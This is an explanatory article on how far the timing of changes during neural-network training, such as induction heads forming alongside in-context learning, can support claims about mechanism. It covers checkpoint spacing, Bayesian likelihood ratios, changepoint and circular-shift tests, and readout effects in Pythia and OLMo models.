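# When timing during training misleads: judging developmental evidence about a neural network's mechanisms

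## The argument from timing and what it needs

Developmental evidence is evidence about how a trained neural network works, drawn from how the network changed during training. In a common argument from timing, a researcher finds that a structure inside a network appeared at the same point in training as some ability, and concludes that the structure carries out the ability. The standard example is induction heads, components of language models that continue patterns from earlier in a text. They appear in the same early stretch of training in which models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Whether induction heads produce this improvement is a question about mechanism, meaning the internal parts of a network, and their interactions, that produce a given behaviour.

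### Training in brief

A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. For one token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats.

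Training starts with random weights and repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the computer runs the model on some text, computes the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. The batch size is the amount of text in one step. In *Pythia* (2023), which describes a family of openly released language models, a batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. Researchers date events in training by steps or by tokens, and multiplying the number of steps by the batch size gives the number of tokens.

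Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes the learning rate as a multiplier on each adjustment to the weights, so it sets how far they move at each step. Developers usually plan for it to rise from near zero to a peak during warmup, the first stretch of training, and then fall during decay. The seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights, so comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much of a result is due to chance.

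A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Developmental evidence requires checkpoints because each training step overwrites the previous weights. An open suite is a family of models released with their intermediate checkpoints. Pythia is an open suite with 154 checkpoints for each model.

Most large language models are transformers, which process text through a series of layers, each containing several attention heads. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to earlier tokens and copies information to the current position, mainly from those with the highest weights. Most transformers also have MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately.

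### Why the finished weights leave the question open

Someone with a trained network's weights can run the network on any input and remove any part of it to see what breaks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether enough of this work would rule out all but one explanation of the mechanism. They used networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and check them.

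One of their networks, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed the logical function XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers searched its sub-networks, or circuits, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each of these circuits allowed 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved accordingly under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 placements altogether. In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading.

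Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks on toy tasks, and training a network on several functions at once did reduce the number of accounts. Still, some evidence suggests that the problem persists in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits that do the same job in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters (weights). *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that in pretrained language models, alternative small groups of neurons turn up often for questions on which the model is uncertain, but less often where it is confident.

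A researcher who claims that induction heads, and not some other component, carry out an ability needs evidence that favors induction heads over the alternatives. Someone who only wants to predict and control the network may not need to choose between two accounts if both let them do so.

The training record is one place to look for evidence that could decide between accounts of a network. An account of how the network developed has to fit every checkpoint, not just the final weights. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares studying the finished network to anatomy and studying its development to embryology. The record may still leave more than one account, because two structures can grow in step throughout training, in which case extra checkpoints don't help to separate them.

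### Saphra's argument

In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, Naomi Saphra (2023) argued that researchers who look only at the finished model are prone to just-so stories, pleasing explanations of a trait that ignore how it arose. Saphra compared this to biology before Darwin. Europeans once admired the hospitality of birds that fed a cuckoo's chick, and only the evolutionary history shows that the cuckoo tricks the host.

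In Saphra's view, a trained network can contain a structure for reasons other than its usefulness. The structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, having lost a function it had earlier in training. It may be a side effect that never had a function, or it may have been needed only so that other structures could form. Experiments on the finished model do not always reveal such cases, because an intervention often affects only certain kinds of behaviour. An intervention also puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, where it may behave erratically whether or not the altered part matters.

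One example comes from Saphra's own work with several coauthors, who trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the models fell into clusters that generalised differently to new data. They suspected that some runs had become trapped in one region of weight space. But the finished models were equally consistent with one cluster being made up of slower runs that were still moving towards the other. Earlier checkpoints helped to distinguish between these explanations. Models near the centre of a cluster became more tightly connected to it as training went on, as the trapping account predicts, although some other models did cross to the better cluster.

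Selective neurons, which respond to one particular class of input, are a case where an explanation based only on the trained network was wrong. They looked like a promising way to interpret a network. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that one group found these neurons damaged performance, and another later explained why by showing that they were left over from early training.

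Saphra has since put the view more strongly, telling Quanta Magazine (2025) that "nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the weights. Saphra was more careful in the 2023 essay, accepting that researchers can establish some simple claims from a finished model alone and insisting that causal claims require interventions. The essay's modest practical proposal is that researchers repeat any analysis of the last checkpoint on several earlier ones.

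### The induction-head claim

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made the argument from timing that most later work refers to. The team, at Anthropic, studied 34 transformers throughout training, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The induction head uses this information to attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, and raises that token's probability. For example, if a story has already mentioned "the Dursleys" and the model has just read "the Durs" again, the induction head attends to "leys" in the first mention and makes it a more likely prediction. Because this process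 takes two heads in succession, an ordinary transformer with one layer cannot do it.

The ability in question is in-context learning, which here means predicting tokens better as the model reads more of a text. Olsson and colleagues measured it with an in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. Later tokens are easier to predict, so the score is negative, but people usually quote it without the sign. A score of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49, taking geometric averages).

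Four things happened together between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training:

- The in-context learning score went from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training.
- Induction heads formed. The researchers fed the models random sequences of tokens that repeat, and measured how much attention each head paid to the token an induction head ought to pick out.
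- The loss curve showed a small bump, a stretch in which loss fell visibly faster than before or after.
- The models' predictions changed direction. The researchers recorded the loss of each checkpoint on the same 10,000 tokens, treated the 10,000 numbers as a point, and projected the points onto two dimensions. The path a model traced through training turned sharply in this window.

Olsson and colleagues called the episode a phase change, meaning a short stretch of training in which a measured quantity changes much faster than before or after. In their large models it came perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. In their technical notes, they place it earlier for the small models, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, which matters for the question of warmup. Ordinary one-layer models showed none of the four changes.

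The models' predictions also seemed to change in the way induction heads would change them. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models improved mostly where text repeated, as with the last piece of "Dursleys". They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter". Both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley", and after the phase change the models wrongly expected "Dursley" again. The researchers acknowledged that a single paragraph is an anecdote, but this is exactly the mistake an induction head would make.

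They were also unusually explicit about how far all this went. They split the claim into a weak version, that induction heads contribute some of in-context learning, and a strong version, that they contribute most of it. Taking all six of their lines of argument together, they graded the evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
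| Contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Contribute most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The team gave the timing evidence by itself a lower grade, "medium, correlational", for both claims and at every model size. The strong grades for small models come largely from experiments that knocked out attention heads, which the team did not have for its full-scale models. So for large models, the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning relies heavily on coincidence in time and resemblance to small models.

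### The argument as premises

The full argument from timing needs five premises. In the table, "onset" means the point in training when a structure or ability first passes a stated threshold.

| Premise | How it can fail | Section with the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The dates of both onsets are right | The checkpoints are too sparse, or a score responds to something other than the structure or ability | *Dating the two events from a limited set of checkpoints*; *Checking what the measurement responds to* |
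| 2. The onsets coincide | One came well before the other, between the same two checkpoints | *Dating the two events from a limited set of checkpoints* |
| 3. No outside event explains both | A planned change in the learning rate or another setting falls in the same window | *Checking whether warmup explains the timing*; *Checking later changes in the training schedule* |
| 4. No other structure explains the ability | Something else that formed in the window does the work | *Listing what else changed at the same time*; *Intervening during training to test the link* |
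| 5. The result holds for the model of interest | It depends on the seed, the size of the model or the stage of training | *Repeating the run and predicting the timing in advance*; *Which models can be examined, and how far the findings carry* |

The first two premises establish that two onsets coincide, as far as the available checkpoints can show. The step from coincidence to mechanism depends entirely on the other three. People who make the argument tend to put their effort into the first two, because those produce the striking graphs.

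Olsson and colleagues raised several of these worries about their own case. They had only about 15 points in time for the large models, which bears on the second premise. On the third, they reported that the window did not appear to match any scheduled change in training. Their main concern was with the fourth, because the phase change might be the point at which a model can first combine heads from different layers, with induction heads being one result among many. That change would be a shared cause of the structure and the ability, which would then appear together without one producing the other.

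The fifth premise applies to the same model later in training as well as to other models. Even if a score stays at 0.4 nats, different parts of the model may come to produce it, and Olsson and colleagues considered their case stronger for the phase change than for the end of training. Later studies, summarised by Biderman and colleagues, support this caution. They found that in-context learning can be confined to an early stage of training, and that models rely less on induction heads for a task as they store that task in their weights.

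### What a coincidence is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much a coincidence should move someone's opinion:

odds after = odds before × P(coincidence | mechanism) / P(coincidence | no such mechanism)

Here "mechanism" stands for the hypothesis that the structure carries out the ability. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the two onsets would coincide if the hypothesis were true with how often they would if it were false. If the ratio is 1, the coincidence is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

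The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. If the structure does carry out the ability, the two onsets should usually coincide, so we can set the numerator at 0.9. It is below 1 because a mechanism can build up gradually before the ability shows, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on the internals of neural networks. For the denominator, we can assume that the checkpoints divide training into twelve intervals and that an unrelated ability is equally likely to appear in any of them. The chance that it appears in the same interval as the structure is then 1/12, or 0.083, and the ratio is 0.9/0.083 ≈ 11. Someone who began at odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, should move to about 73%.

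That calculation assumes that chance is the only alternative to the mechanism. Suppose instead that a shared cause is likely enough that the onsets would coincide 60% of the time even if the structure did nothing for the ability. The ratio falls to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the same person, looking at the same graphs, moves only from 20% to 27%.

Even a slight suspicion of a shared cause can weaken the evidence. Let q be the probability that a shared cause is at work if the hypothesis is false, and suppose a shared cause makes the onsets coincide as reliably as the mechanism would. The denominator then becomes 0.9q + 0.083(1 − q).

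| q | P(coincidence given no such mechanism) | Likelihood ratio | Probability after, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 10.8 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.165 | 5.5 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 20% |

A one-in-ten allowance for a shared cause already cuts the ratio in half.

The same arithmetic applies to Olsson and colleagues' argument that two sharp transitions would hardly coincide across so many models by pure chance. This argument does rule out pure chance, but if a shared cause operates in one transformer, it probably operates in all of them, so more models of the same kind cannot rule it out. Under the assumptions above, the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/q, however many models show the coincidence. If q is 0.1, the limit is 10, and two models already bring the ratio to about 9. If q is 0.63, the limit is 1.6, and the first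 model already brings the ratio to 1.5, so dozens more add almost nothing. Olsson and colleagues themselves concluded that there was almost surely some connection, but left open that it ran through a third factor.

Anything that lowers q does help. For example, researchers can show that no planned change in training falls in the window, or they can carry out a training-time intervention. This is a deliberate change to training that blocks, speeds up or delays the structure, to see whether the ability is affected in the same way.

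Barez and colleagues make the strongest claim for developmental evidence on this ground. They note that removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint. It does not show that the formation of the induction circuit caused in-context learning to develop. The training history can supply evidence on that question that no single checkpoint contains. That seems right, but the evidence they cite is an intervention. A change to the architecture made induction heads easier to form, and both the heads and in-context learning appeared earlier. In their account, timing alone only helps identify candidates for the mechanism. Once a researcher knows when a change occurred, the components that changed in that window become candidates. A large model has thousands of components, so a short list is useful, and it takes little work to produce where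 the checkpoints already exist.

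## Dating the two events from a limited set of checkpoints

To tell whether two onsets coincide, a researcher needs to date each one precisely enough. Checkpoints can only narrow each onset to an interval. If a score is below its threshold at one checkpoint and above it at the next, the onset came between the two.

### Onsets as intervals

Olsson and colleagues had two very different sets of checkpoints. They trained their small models for 10,000 steps and saved a copy every 50 steps, giving 200 checkpoints per model. Each step covered 2^20 (about 1.05 million) tokens, so neighbouring checkpoints are about 52 million tokens apart. The phase change in these models lasts from roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens and spans almost 40 checkpoints.

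The full-scale models have checkpoints at every power-of-two step from 32 (2^5) to 131,072 (2^17), plus one or two final saves, for a total of 15 checkpoints, or 14 for the largest model. At 2^20 tokens per step, the checkpoints closest to the phase change are at about 1.1, 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls within the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The two largest models may have none in the window, because their number of tokens per step rose after step 2,048. If it doubled immediately, their next checkpoint is at 6.4 billion tokens.

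Suppose the induction heads and the in-context learning score are both low at 2.1 billion tokens and both high at the next checkpoint, at 4.3 billion. That interval is as long as the whole phase change in a small model. The heads could have formed at 2.4 billion tokens and the score improved at 3.9 billion, or the other way round, and the graphs would look the same. Testing more models doesn't help if they share the same checkpoint schedule, because the gap would be invisible in all of them.

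Intervals also limit what we can conclude about the order of the two events. If one onset lies between a₁ and a₂ and the other between b₁ and b₂, the time of the second minus the time of the first is between b₁ − a₂ and b₂ − a₁. If that range includes both negative and positive values, the order is unknown. If the intervals are adjacent, the order is known, but the gap could be anything from almost nothing to the combined length of both intervals.

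Researchers often report the first checkpoint past the threshold as if it were the date of the event. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) does this for induction heads and attention sinks (heads that put most of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is). It uses about ten checkpoints from each of three models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B (from an open suite by the Allen Institute for AI) and OLMoE, a related model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

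| Event | Date in Xu's table (billion tokens) | Interval the checkpoints support |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B has three induction heads | 6 | 1.1 to 6.3 |
| OLMo 1B has three induction heads | 23 | 10 to 23 |
| OLMoE has three induction heads | 20 | Any time before 20 |
| Half of OLMo 1B's heads are attention sinks | 264 | 117 to 264 |

OLMoE had already passed the threshold at its first public checkpoint, so that checkpoint gives only an upper limit on the date. For OLMo 1B, Xu reports that the sinks came 11.5 times later in training than the induction heads. The intervals between checkpoints allow any factor from about 5 to 26, so the sinks came later, but how much later is quite uncertain.

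### How often unrelated onsets coincide

As in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the 13 checkpoints from step 2^5 to step 2^17 divide training into 12 intervals, so two unrelated onsets fall in the same interval 8% of the time.

People also tend to count onsets in neighbouring intervals as a match, since a little noise can push a score over its threshold one checkpoint early or late. With n intervals there are n² equally likely pairs of positions. The onsets share an interval in n of these pairs and are neighbours in 2(n − 1), so the chance of a match is (3n − 2)/n². For 12 intervals that is 34/144, or about 24%.

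Both figures assume that an unrelated ability could appear at any stage. But models learn a great deal early on, and *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that many developmental studies date their transitions to early training. If two unrelated onsets must both fall in the four intervals between steps 512 and 8,192 (about 0.5 to 8.6 billion tokens), they share an interval 25% of the time and fall in the same or adjacent intervals 62.5% of the time.

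The next table extends the Bayes' rule example to each kind of coincidence, ignoring the possibility of a shared cause. It keeps the 90% chance that a real mechanism puts both onsets in the same interval, and assumes that it otherwise puts them in adjacent intervals.

| Intervals available | What counts as coinciding | Chance if unrelated | Likelihood ratio | Probability after, starting from 20% |
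|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Same interval | 8.3% | 10.8 | 73% |
| 12 | Same or adjacent | 23.6% | 4.2 | 51% |
| 4 | Same interval | 25% | 3.6 | 47% |
| 4 | Same or adjacent | 62.5% | 1.6 | 29% |

For the full-scale models, the four-interval rows are probably closer to the truth. It is hard to believe that unrelated onsets are spread evenly over tokens instead of over doublings, because half of all abilities would then appear in the last doubling. That assumption would make the coincidence look very impressive, since the interval from 2.1 to 4.3 billion tokens is 1/64 of the training up to step 2^17, and an unrelated onset would land there 1.6% of the time.

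The small models allow a much better comparison. Even if both onsets have to fall within the phase change, which spans about 38 checkpoint intervals, unrelated onsets would fall in the same or adjacent intervals only 8% of the time. But intervals this short can also separate related onsets, because a mechanism can build up before the ability shows. A researcher therefore has to decide, preferably before looking at the data, how large a gap still counts as simultaneous.

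The chance of a coincidence also grows with the number of structures examined. With 12 intervals, someone who screens eight unrelated structures has about a 50% chance of finding at least one that shares an interval with the ability (1 − (11/12)^8). With four intervals, the chance is about 90%. This matters for large models, where researchers can easily score thousands of components and then write about the one that fits.

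### Choices made after seeing the data

All of these figures are calculated for fixed checkpoints, thresholds and windows. In most studies, the researcher chooses at least some of them after seeing the curves, and each of these choices, even when made in good faith, is another chance for the onsets to line up.

The choice of checkpoints can determine whether a pattern appears. He et al. studied the readout of Pythia-1B, the final matrix that turns a hidden state into scores for each possible next token. They described its development with 24,576 recurring directions, called features, which they fitted to 32 checkpoints at once and sorted by when each was strong. About 24% were "early-decaying", meaning strong at first and weaker later. When they fitted features to a different set of 32 checkpoints from the same model, starting at step 256, the share fell to 0.02%.

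He and colleagues also kept the original features and removed only the part of their curves before step 256, and the early-decaying share stayed at 25%. So the earliest checkpoints affected which features the method found. This makes it risky to compare models whose checkpoints cover different ranges. OLMo-2-7B, the other kind of model in the study, has few early-decaying features, but the checkpoints He and colleagues used for it begin at step 150. They conclude that the checkpoint range could explain the difference even if OLMo-2-7B developed in the same way.

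The problem can arise with any method that fits one description to a whole series of checkpoints. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026), for example, breaks the recorded changes in a network's weights into a few collective directions. Honarvar states that these directions come from the complete record after training and depend on the checkpoint schedule.

Thresholds matter most when a change is slow. Xu gives the first checkpoint at which attention sinks made up various shares of each model's heads:

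| Share of heads that are sinks | Pythia 1B (billion tokens) | OLMo 1B (billion tokens) | OLMoE (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 30% | 80 | 264 | 104 |
| 50% | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| 70% | Never | 264 | 1,677 |

In OLMo 1B, the choice of threshold doesn't affect the date, because the share of heads that are sinks passed all four thresholds between two checkpoints. In Pythia 1B, raising the threshold from 10% to 50% makes the date later by a factor of 50. The sinks appear at the same checkpoint as the induction heads with the lower threshold, and at the very end of training with the higher one. A single head can also change the date. At 21 billion tokens, 38 of Pythia 1B's 128 heads (29.7%) were sinks, so one more would have moved the 30% date from 80 billion tokens to 21 billion.

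Olsson and colleagues marked the phase change on their graphs where the in-context learning score was changing fastest, so in-context learning was bound to improve inside that window. Of the four changes they report there, only the other three could have fallen outside it. Two of those three, the bump in the loss curve and the turn in the models' predictions, come from the same per-token losses as the in-context learning score. Only the formation of induction heads was measured separately, so the evidence is closer to one independent coincidence than to four.

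A wider window is also more likely to contain an unrelated onset by chance. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens spans one doubling, while a window from 1 to 5 billion tokens, which would also include the small models' phase change, spans 2.3 doublings. If unrelated onsets are equally likely in every doubling, they are 2.3 times as likely to fall in the wider window as in the narrower one.

The time axis affects which changes look sudden. A quantity that grows at a constant rate per token makes half of its total gain during the last doubling of the token count, so on a logarithmic axis it appears to surge late. Olsson and colleagues plotted most of their small-model curves on a linear axis and most of their full-scale curves on a logarithmic one, so readers can't reliably compare the steepness of the two sets by eye.

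In OLMo 1B, the share of attention heads that are attention sinks rose from 7.4% at 117 billion tokens to 70.3% at 264 billion, which Xu calls a sharp phase transition. Those two checkpoints are 147 billion tokens and 70,000 steps apart, so the share could have jumped within a few hundred steps or climbed steadily at 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens. Xu acknowledges that the real transition may be sharper or smoother than the checkpoints suggest.

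Xu contrasts this with a gradual rise in Pythia 1B, where the share went from 10.9% to 29.7% between 6.3 and 21 billion tokens, or about 1.3 points per billion tokens. Per token, this "gradual" rise was three times as fast as the "sharp" one in OLMo 1B, but per doubling of training tokens, OLMo 1B rose five times as fast (54 points against 11). Either axis is defensible, but anyone who claims that one model changed suddenly and another did not should state which axis they are using.

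The meaning of "early" can also depend on the range of checkpoints. He et al. defined it as the first 35% of the logarithmic range that their checkpoints cover. That period ends at step 62 for Pythia, whose checkpoints begin at step 0, and at step 3,197 for OLMo-2-7B.

### Changepoint tests

A changepoint test finds breaks in a series by rule instead of by eye. It cuts the series into segments so that the readings within each segment stay close to a common level. Every extra cut improves the fit, so the method adds a penalty for each cut and reports a break only if the improvement exceeds the penalty.

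Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, ran such a test, called PELT, on an index computed at 19 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models. The index measures how abruptly linguistic information becomes available from one layer of the model to the next. For each layer, Rahbar trained a simple classifier to recover facts such as whether a sentence is grammatical, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the classifiers' accuracy across layers and used the curve's steepness as the index.

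Before collecting the data, Rahbar predicted that the index would jump when induction heads form. In the 410-million-parameter model, the test found a break at step 256, with the index averaging 39.6 before it and 66.0 after. Rahbar puts the formation of induction heads at about step 2,000, roughly eight times as many steps into training. Rahbar still counts the prediction as partly confirmed for this model, which seems generous, since the timing was the main part of it. Readers can judge this for themselves because Rahbar fixed the prediction in advance.

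The test found no break in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The index reached about 291 between steps 256 and 1,000 and was close to zero from step 4,000 onwards. Rahbar suspects that the high values are artefacts of fitting steep curves to noisy data, and noise of that size makes a break hard to detect. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) interprets the same model's training as a phase transition, using different measurements of how the model's internal representations of a document's tokens are spread out. A changepoint result applies to one measured series and depends on its noise, so it can't settle whether a model as a whole went through a transition.

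The choice of checkpoints affects these tests too. In its usual form, PELT uses the order of the readings but not the number of training steps between them. Ten of Rahbar's 19 checkpoints come from steps 0 to 256, the first 0.2% of training. If the 19 checkpoints were evenly spaced, only the one at step 0 would fall in that stretch, and a researcher could not find a break there.

### Circular-shift tests

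A changepoint test dates events in one series. To find out whether several series change together more than chance would explain, He and colleagues used a circular-shift test. It works like this:

1. For each series, calculate how much it changed between each checkpoint and the next.
2. Calculate a score that is high only where the series change at the same time.
3. Slide each series along by its own random number of places, moving the values that run off the end back to the beginning. Each series keeps its shape, including any sudden bursts, but loses its alignment with the others. Calculate the score again.
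4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the shifted series score at least as high as the real ones. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of repeats plus one.

He and colleagues applied the test to six measures of change in the readout, including how much its features changed in strength and how far they turned in direction. They looked for the window in which all six measures were high together. Each candidate window covered about a threefold increase in the number of training steps. With 200 repeats, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. To check how stable the choice of window was, they drew 400 random resamples of the features and repeated the search on each.

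| Model | Window found (steps) | p-value | Resamples that gave the same window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 512 to 1,600 | 0.005 | 370 of 400 |
| Pythia-1B | 512 to 1,600 | 0.005 | 283 of 400 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 512 to 1,600 | 0.04 | 222 of 400 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9,000 to 28,000 | 0.12 | 399 of 400 |

In the last row, almost every resample of OLMo-2-7B's features gave the same window, but shifted series matched the real score about one time in eight. Resampling the features barely changes the timing of the six measures, so a window can be highly reproducible and still be no better than a chance alignment.

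The p-values may be somewhat too low. He and colleagues appear to have calculated them window by window and then reported the window that stood out most, and the best of many windows will often look good by luck. A stricter test would also take the best window from each set of shifted series. The results for the two smaller Pythia models would probably remain significant under this test, but the 0.04 for Pythia-6.9B might not.

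The same test could compare the growth of induction heads with the in-context learning score, but sparse checkpoints would limit it. Two series over 12 intervals have only 11 possible shifts apart from the real alignment, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/12, or about 0.08, however well the curves match. For the small models, which have 199 intervals, the minimum is about 0.005. He and colleagues could get much lower values from 31 intervals than two series would allow because they shifted six series independently.

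Like agreement across many models, a low p-value rules out only chance. If everything in a network changes quickly at the start of training, the real series will share an early burst that the shifted ones don't, and the p-value will be low. Shifting the series only within early training makes the test harder to pass. Even then, a planned change in the training settings could produce the alignment. In Pythia, for example, warmup ends within the window from step 512 to step 1,600.

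### Narrowing the intervals

The easiest way to date the events more precisely is to use checkpoints that already exist. The series Xu used to date events in Pythia 1B jumps from step 512 to step 3,000, or from 1.1 to 6.3 billion tokens, and Xu notes that only finer checkpoints could separate the events in between. Pythia has public checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. Xu used the one at step 1,000 in a separate check of the noise in the induction measure, and the strongest head there already scored 125, above the threshold of 50 for an induction head. So the first induction head had formed by 2.1 billion tokens, although the main series shows none before 6.3 billion.

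Existing checkpoints will not always be enough to date both events. Pythia's checkpoints are closely spaced up to step 512 and then come every 1,000 steps. At 2.1 million tokens a step, a phase change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens would run from about step 1,190 to step 2,380. Only one of the 154 checkpoints, at step 2,000, falls in that range.

The chance calculation gives a rough idea of how many checkpoints a study needs. With about 60 intervals in the stretch of training where the onsets are plausible, two unrelated onsets will land in the same or adjacent intervals about 5% of the time. If only onsets in the same interval count as coinciding, 20 intervals are enough. Olsson and colleagues' small models had 57 intervals in their first 3 billion tokens.

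Someone who controls the training run doesn't need checkpoints that close together throughout. They can locate the event with sparse checkpoints, then restart from the last one before it and save more often. Saving every 50 steps from step 2,048 to step 4,096 adds about 41 checkpoints, or roughly a terabyte for a model with 13 billion parameters at two bytes each. To repeat the original run, they also need the optimizer's saved state (the running averages it uses to adjust the weights) and the same data in the same order.

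However closely spaced the checkpoints are, a study should report both ends of the interval for each onset and repeat the dating with several thresholds. A coincidence that holds at only one threshold is weak evidence. Researchers should record their rules for onset, the window and the time axis before anyone looks at the curves. If they have already seen one model's curves, they can still set the rules in advance for the next model.

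He and colleagues give a good example of an explicit onset rule. They trained classifiers to recognise 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals, from the readout of Pythia-160M. A category's onset is the first checkpoint at which accuracy is at least 0.55 and at least 0.05 above its value before training, provided both conditions still hold at the next two checkpoints. This last requirement prevents a single noisy reading from setting the date. All 35 onsets fell between steps 128 and 1,000.

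For 33 of the 35 categories, the largest gain came in one of the three intervals between steps 128 and 1,000. By the paper's calculation, only three or four would have landed there if each category's largest gain had fallen in a random one of the 31 intervals. But all 35 categories come from the same matrix in the same training run, so they provide much less evidence than 35 independent results would.

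## Checking what the measurement responds to

An ability can seem to begin when the measurement first becomes able to detect it. Most studies date an ability by the model's outputs, which depend both on what the model has computed and on the readout, which turns the result into scores for possible next tokens. The readout changes quickly early in training, so better outputs may only reflect a better readout. Pass/fail scoring can also distort the date by making steady improvement look like a jump.

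### How the readout affects a score

After its last layer, a model has a hidden state for the current position, which is a list of numbers (4,096 in Pythia-6.9B) computed from the text so far. The readout contains one row of the same length for every token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the hidden state by a token's row, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get the token's score, or logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

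Write h for the hidden state and w for a token's row, so that the logit is h·w. By a later checkpoint they have become h + Δh and w + Δw. Multiplying out the new logit and subtracting the old one gives

change in logit = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

The first term comes from the change in the hidden state, the second from the change in the readout, and the third from both changing together. The logits show only the sum of the three, as He and colleagues point out.

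Here is an example with invented numbers, for a model choosing between "is" and "are". Let the hidden state be h = (1, 2), and let d be the readout's row for "are" minus its row for "is". The model chooses "are" if h·d is positive. At first d = (1, −0.6), so h·d = −0.2 and the model chooses "is". Later h = (1.1, 2) and d = (1.5, −0.2), so h·d = 1.25 and the model chooses "are". Of the total change of 1.45, the hidden state contributed 0.1, the readout 1.3, and their interaction 0.05. The model's answer changed from wrong to right almost entirely because the readout changed.

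### Probes and readout swaps

He and colleagues used two tools to separate the two contributions. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states to recover a fact, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural. It doesn't use the readout. A readout swap keeps the hidden state from one checkpoint and applies the readout from another, which isolates the term h·Δw.

One of their prompts is "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". At step 1,000, Pythia-1B's own readout gave "is" a higher logit than "are", but applying the final checkpoint's readout to the same hidden state reversed the order.

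On 320 prompts of this kind, swapping in the final readout raised accuracy at step 1,000 from 80% to 92.5%. But when the researchers first rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 57%. The gain therefore depends on the final readout's overall orientation, so accuracy measured with a later readout reflects that readout as well as the earlier hidden states.

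He and colleagues call information "available" once a probe can decode it, and "natively expressed" once the model's own readout scores the right answer above the wrong one. The two can differ because the probe can use any direction in the hidden state that separates singular from plural, while the readout can use only the direction given by the difference between its rows for the two answers.

The table shows results for Pythia-6.9B on three tasks. Guessing scores 50%. In the last task, the model chooses between words such as "herself" and "himself" after "Katherine can't help".

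| Task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own output, step 512 | Own output, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" or "are" | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% |
| Agreement with more varied nouns and verbs | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 60% | 63% | 48% | 90% |

On both agreement tasks, the probe was near its ceiling by step 512, while the model's outputs were no better than guessing. Someone who looked only at the outputs would conclude that the model had learned nothing about subject number by then. On reflexive pronouns, the probe and the outputs improved together.

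A probe's accuracy during training has to be judged against its accuracy before training. In a task that asks which of two people receives an object, a probe scored 93% on the untrained network, so its high accuracy early in training is little evidence of learning. Probes for comparing two numbers started at 86% to 89%, probably because they could learn the value of each number from its token.

The length of the delay is uncertain because Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. On both agreement tasks the outputs had improved by step 1,000, but they may have done so almost immediately after step 512 or nearly 500 steps (about a billion tokens) later.

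It is also unclear whether the readout was what limited these outputs. When He and colleagues applied the other intermediate checkpoints' readouts to the hidden states from step 512, even the best performed at chance on both agreement tasks. So using one of these readouts instead would not have been enough, and the hidden states probably had to change too.

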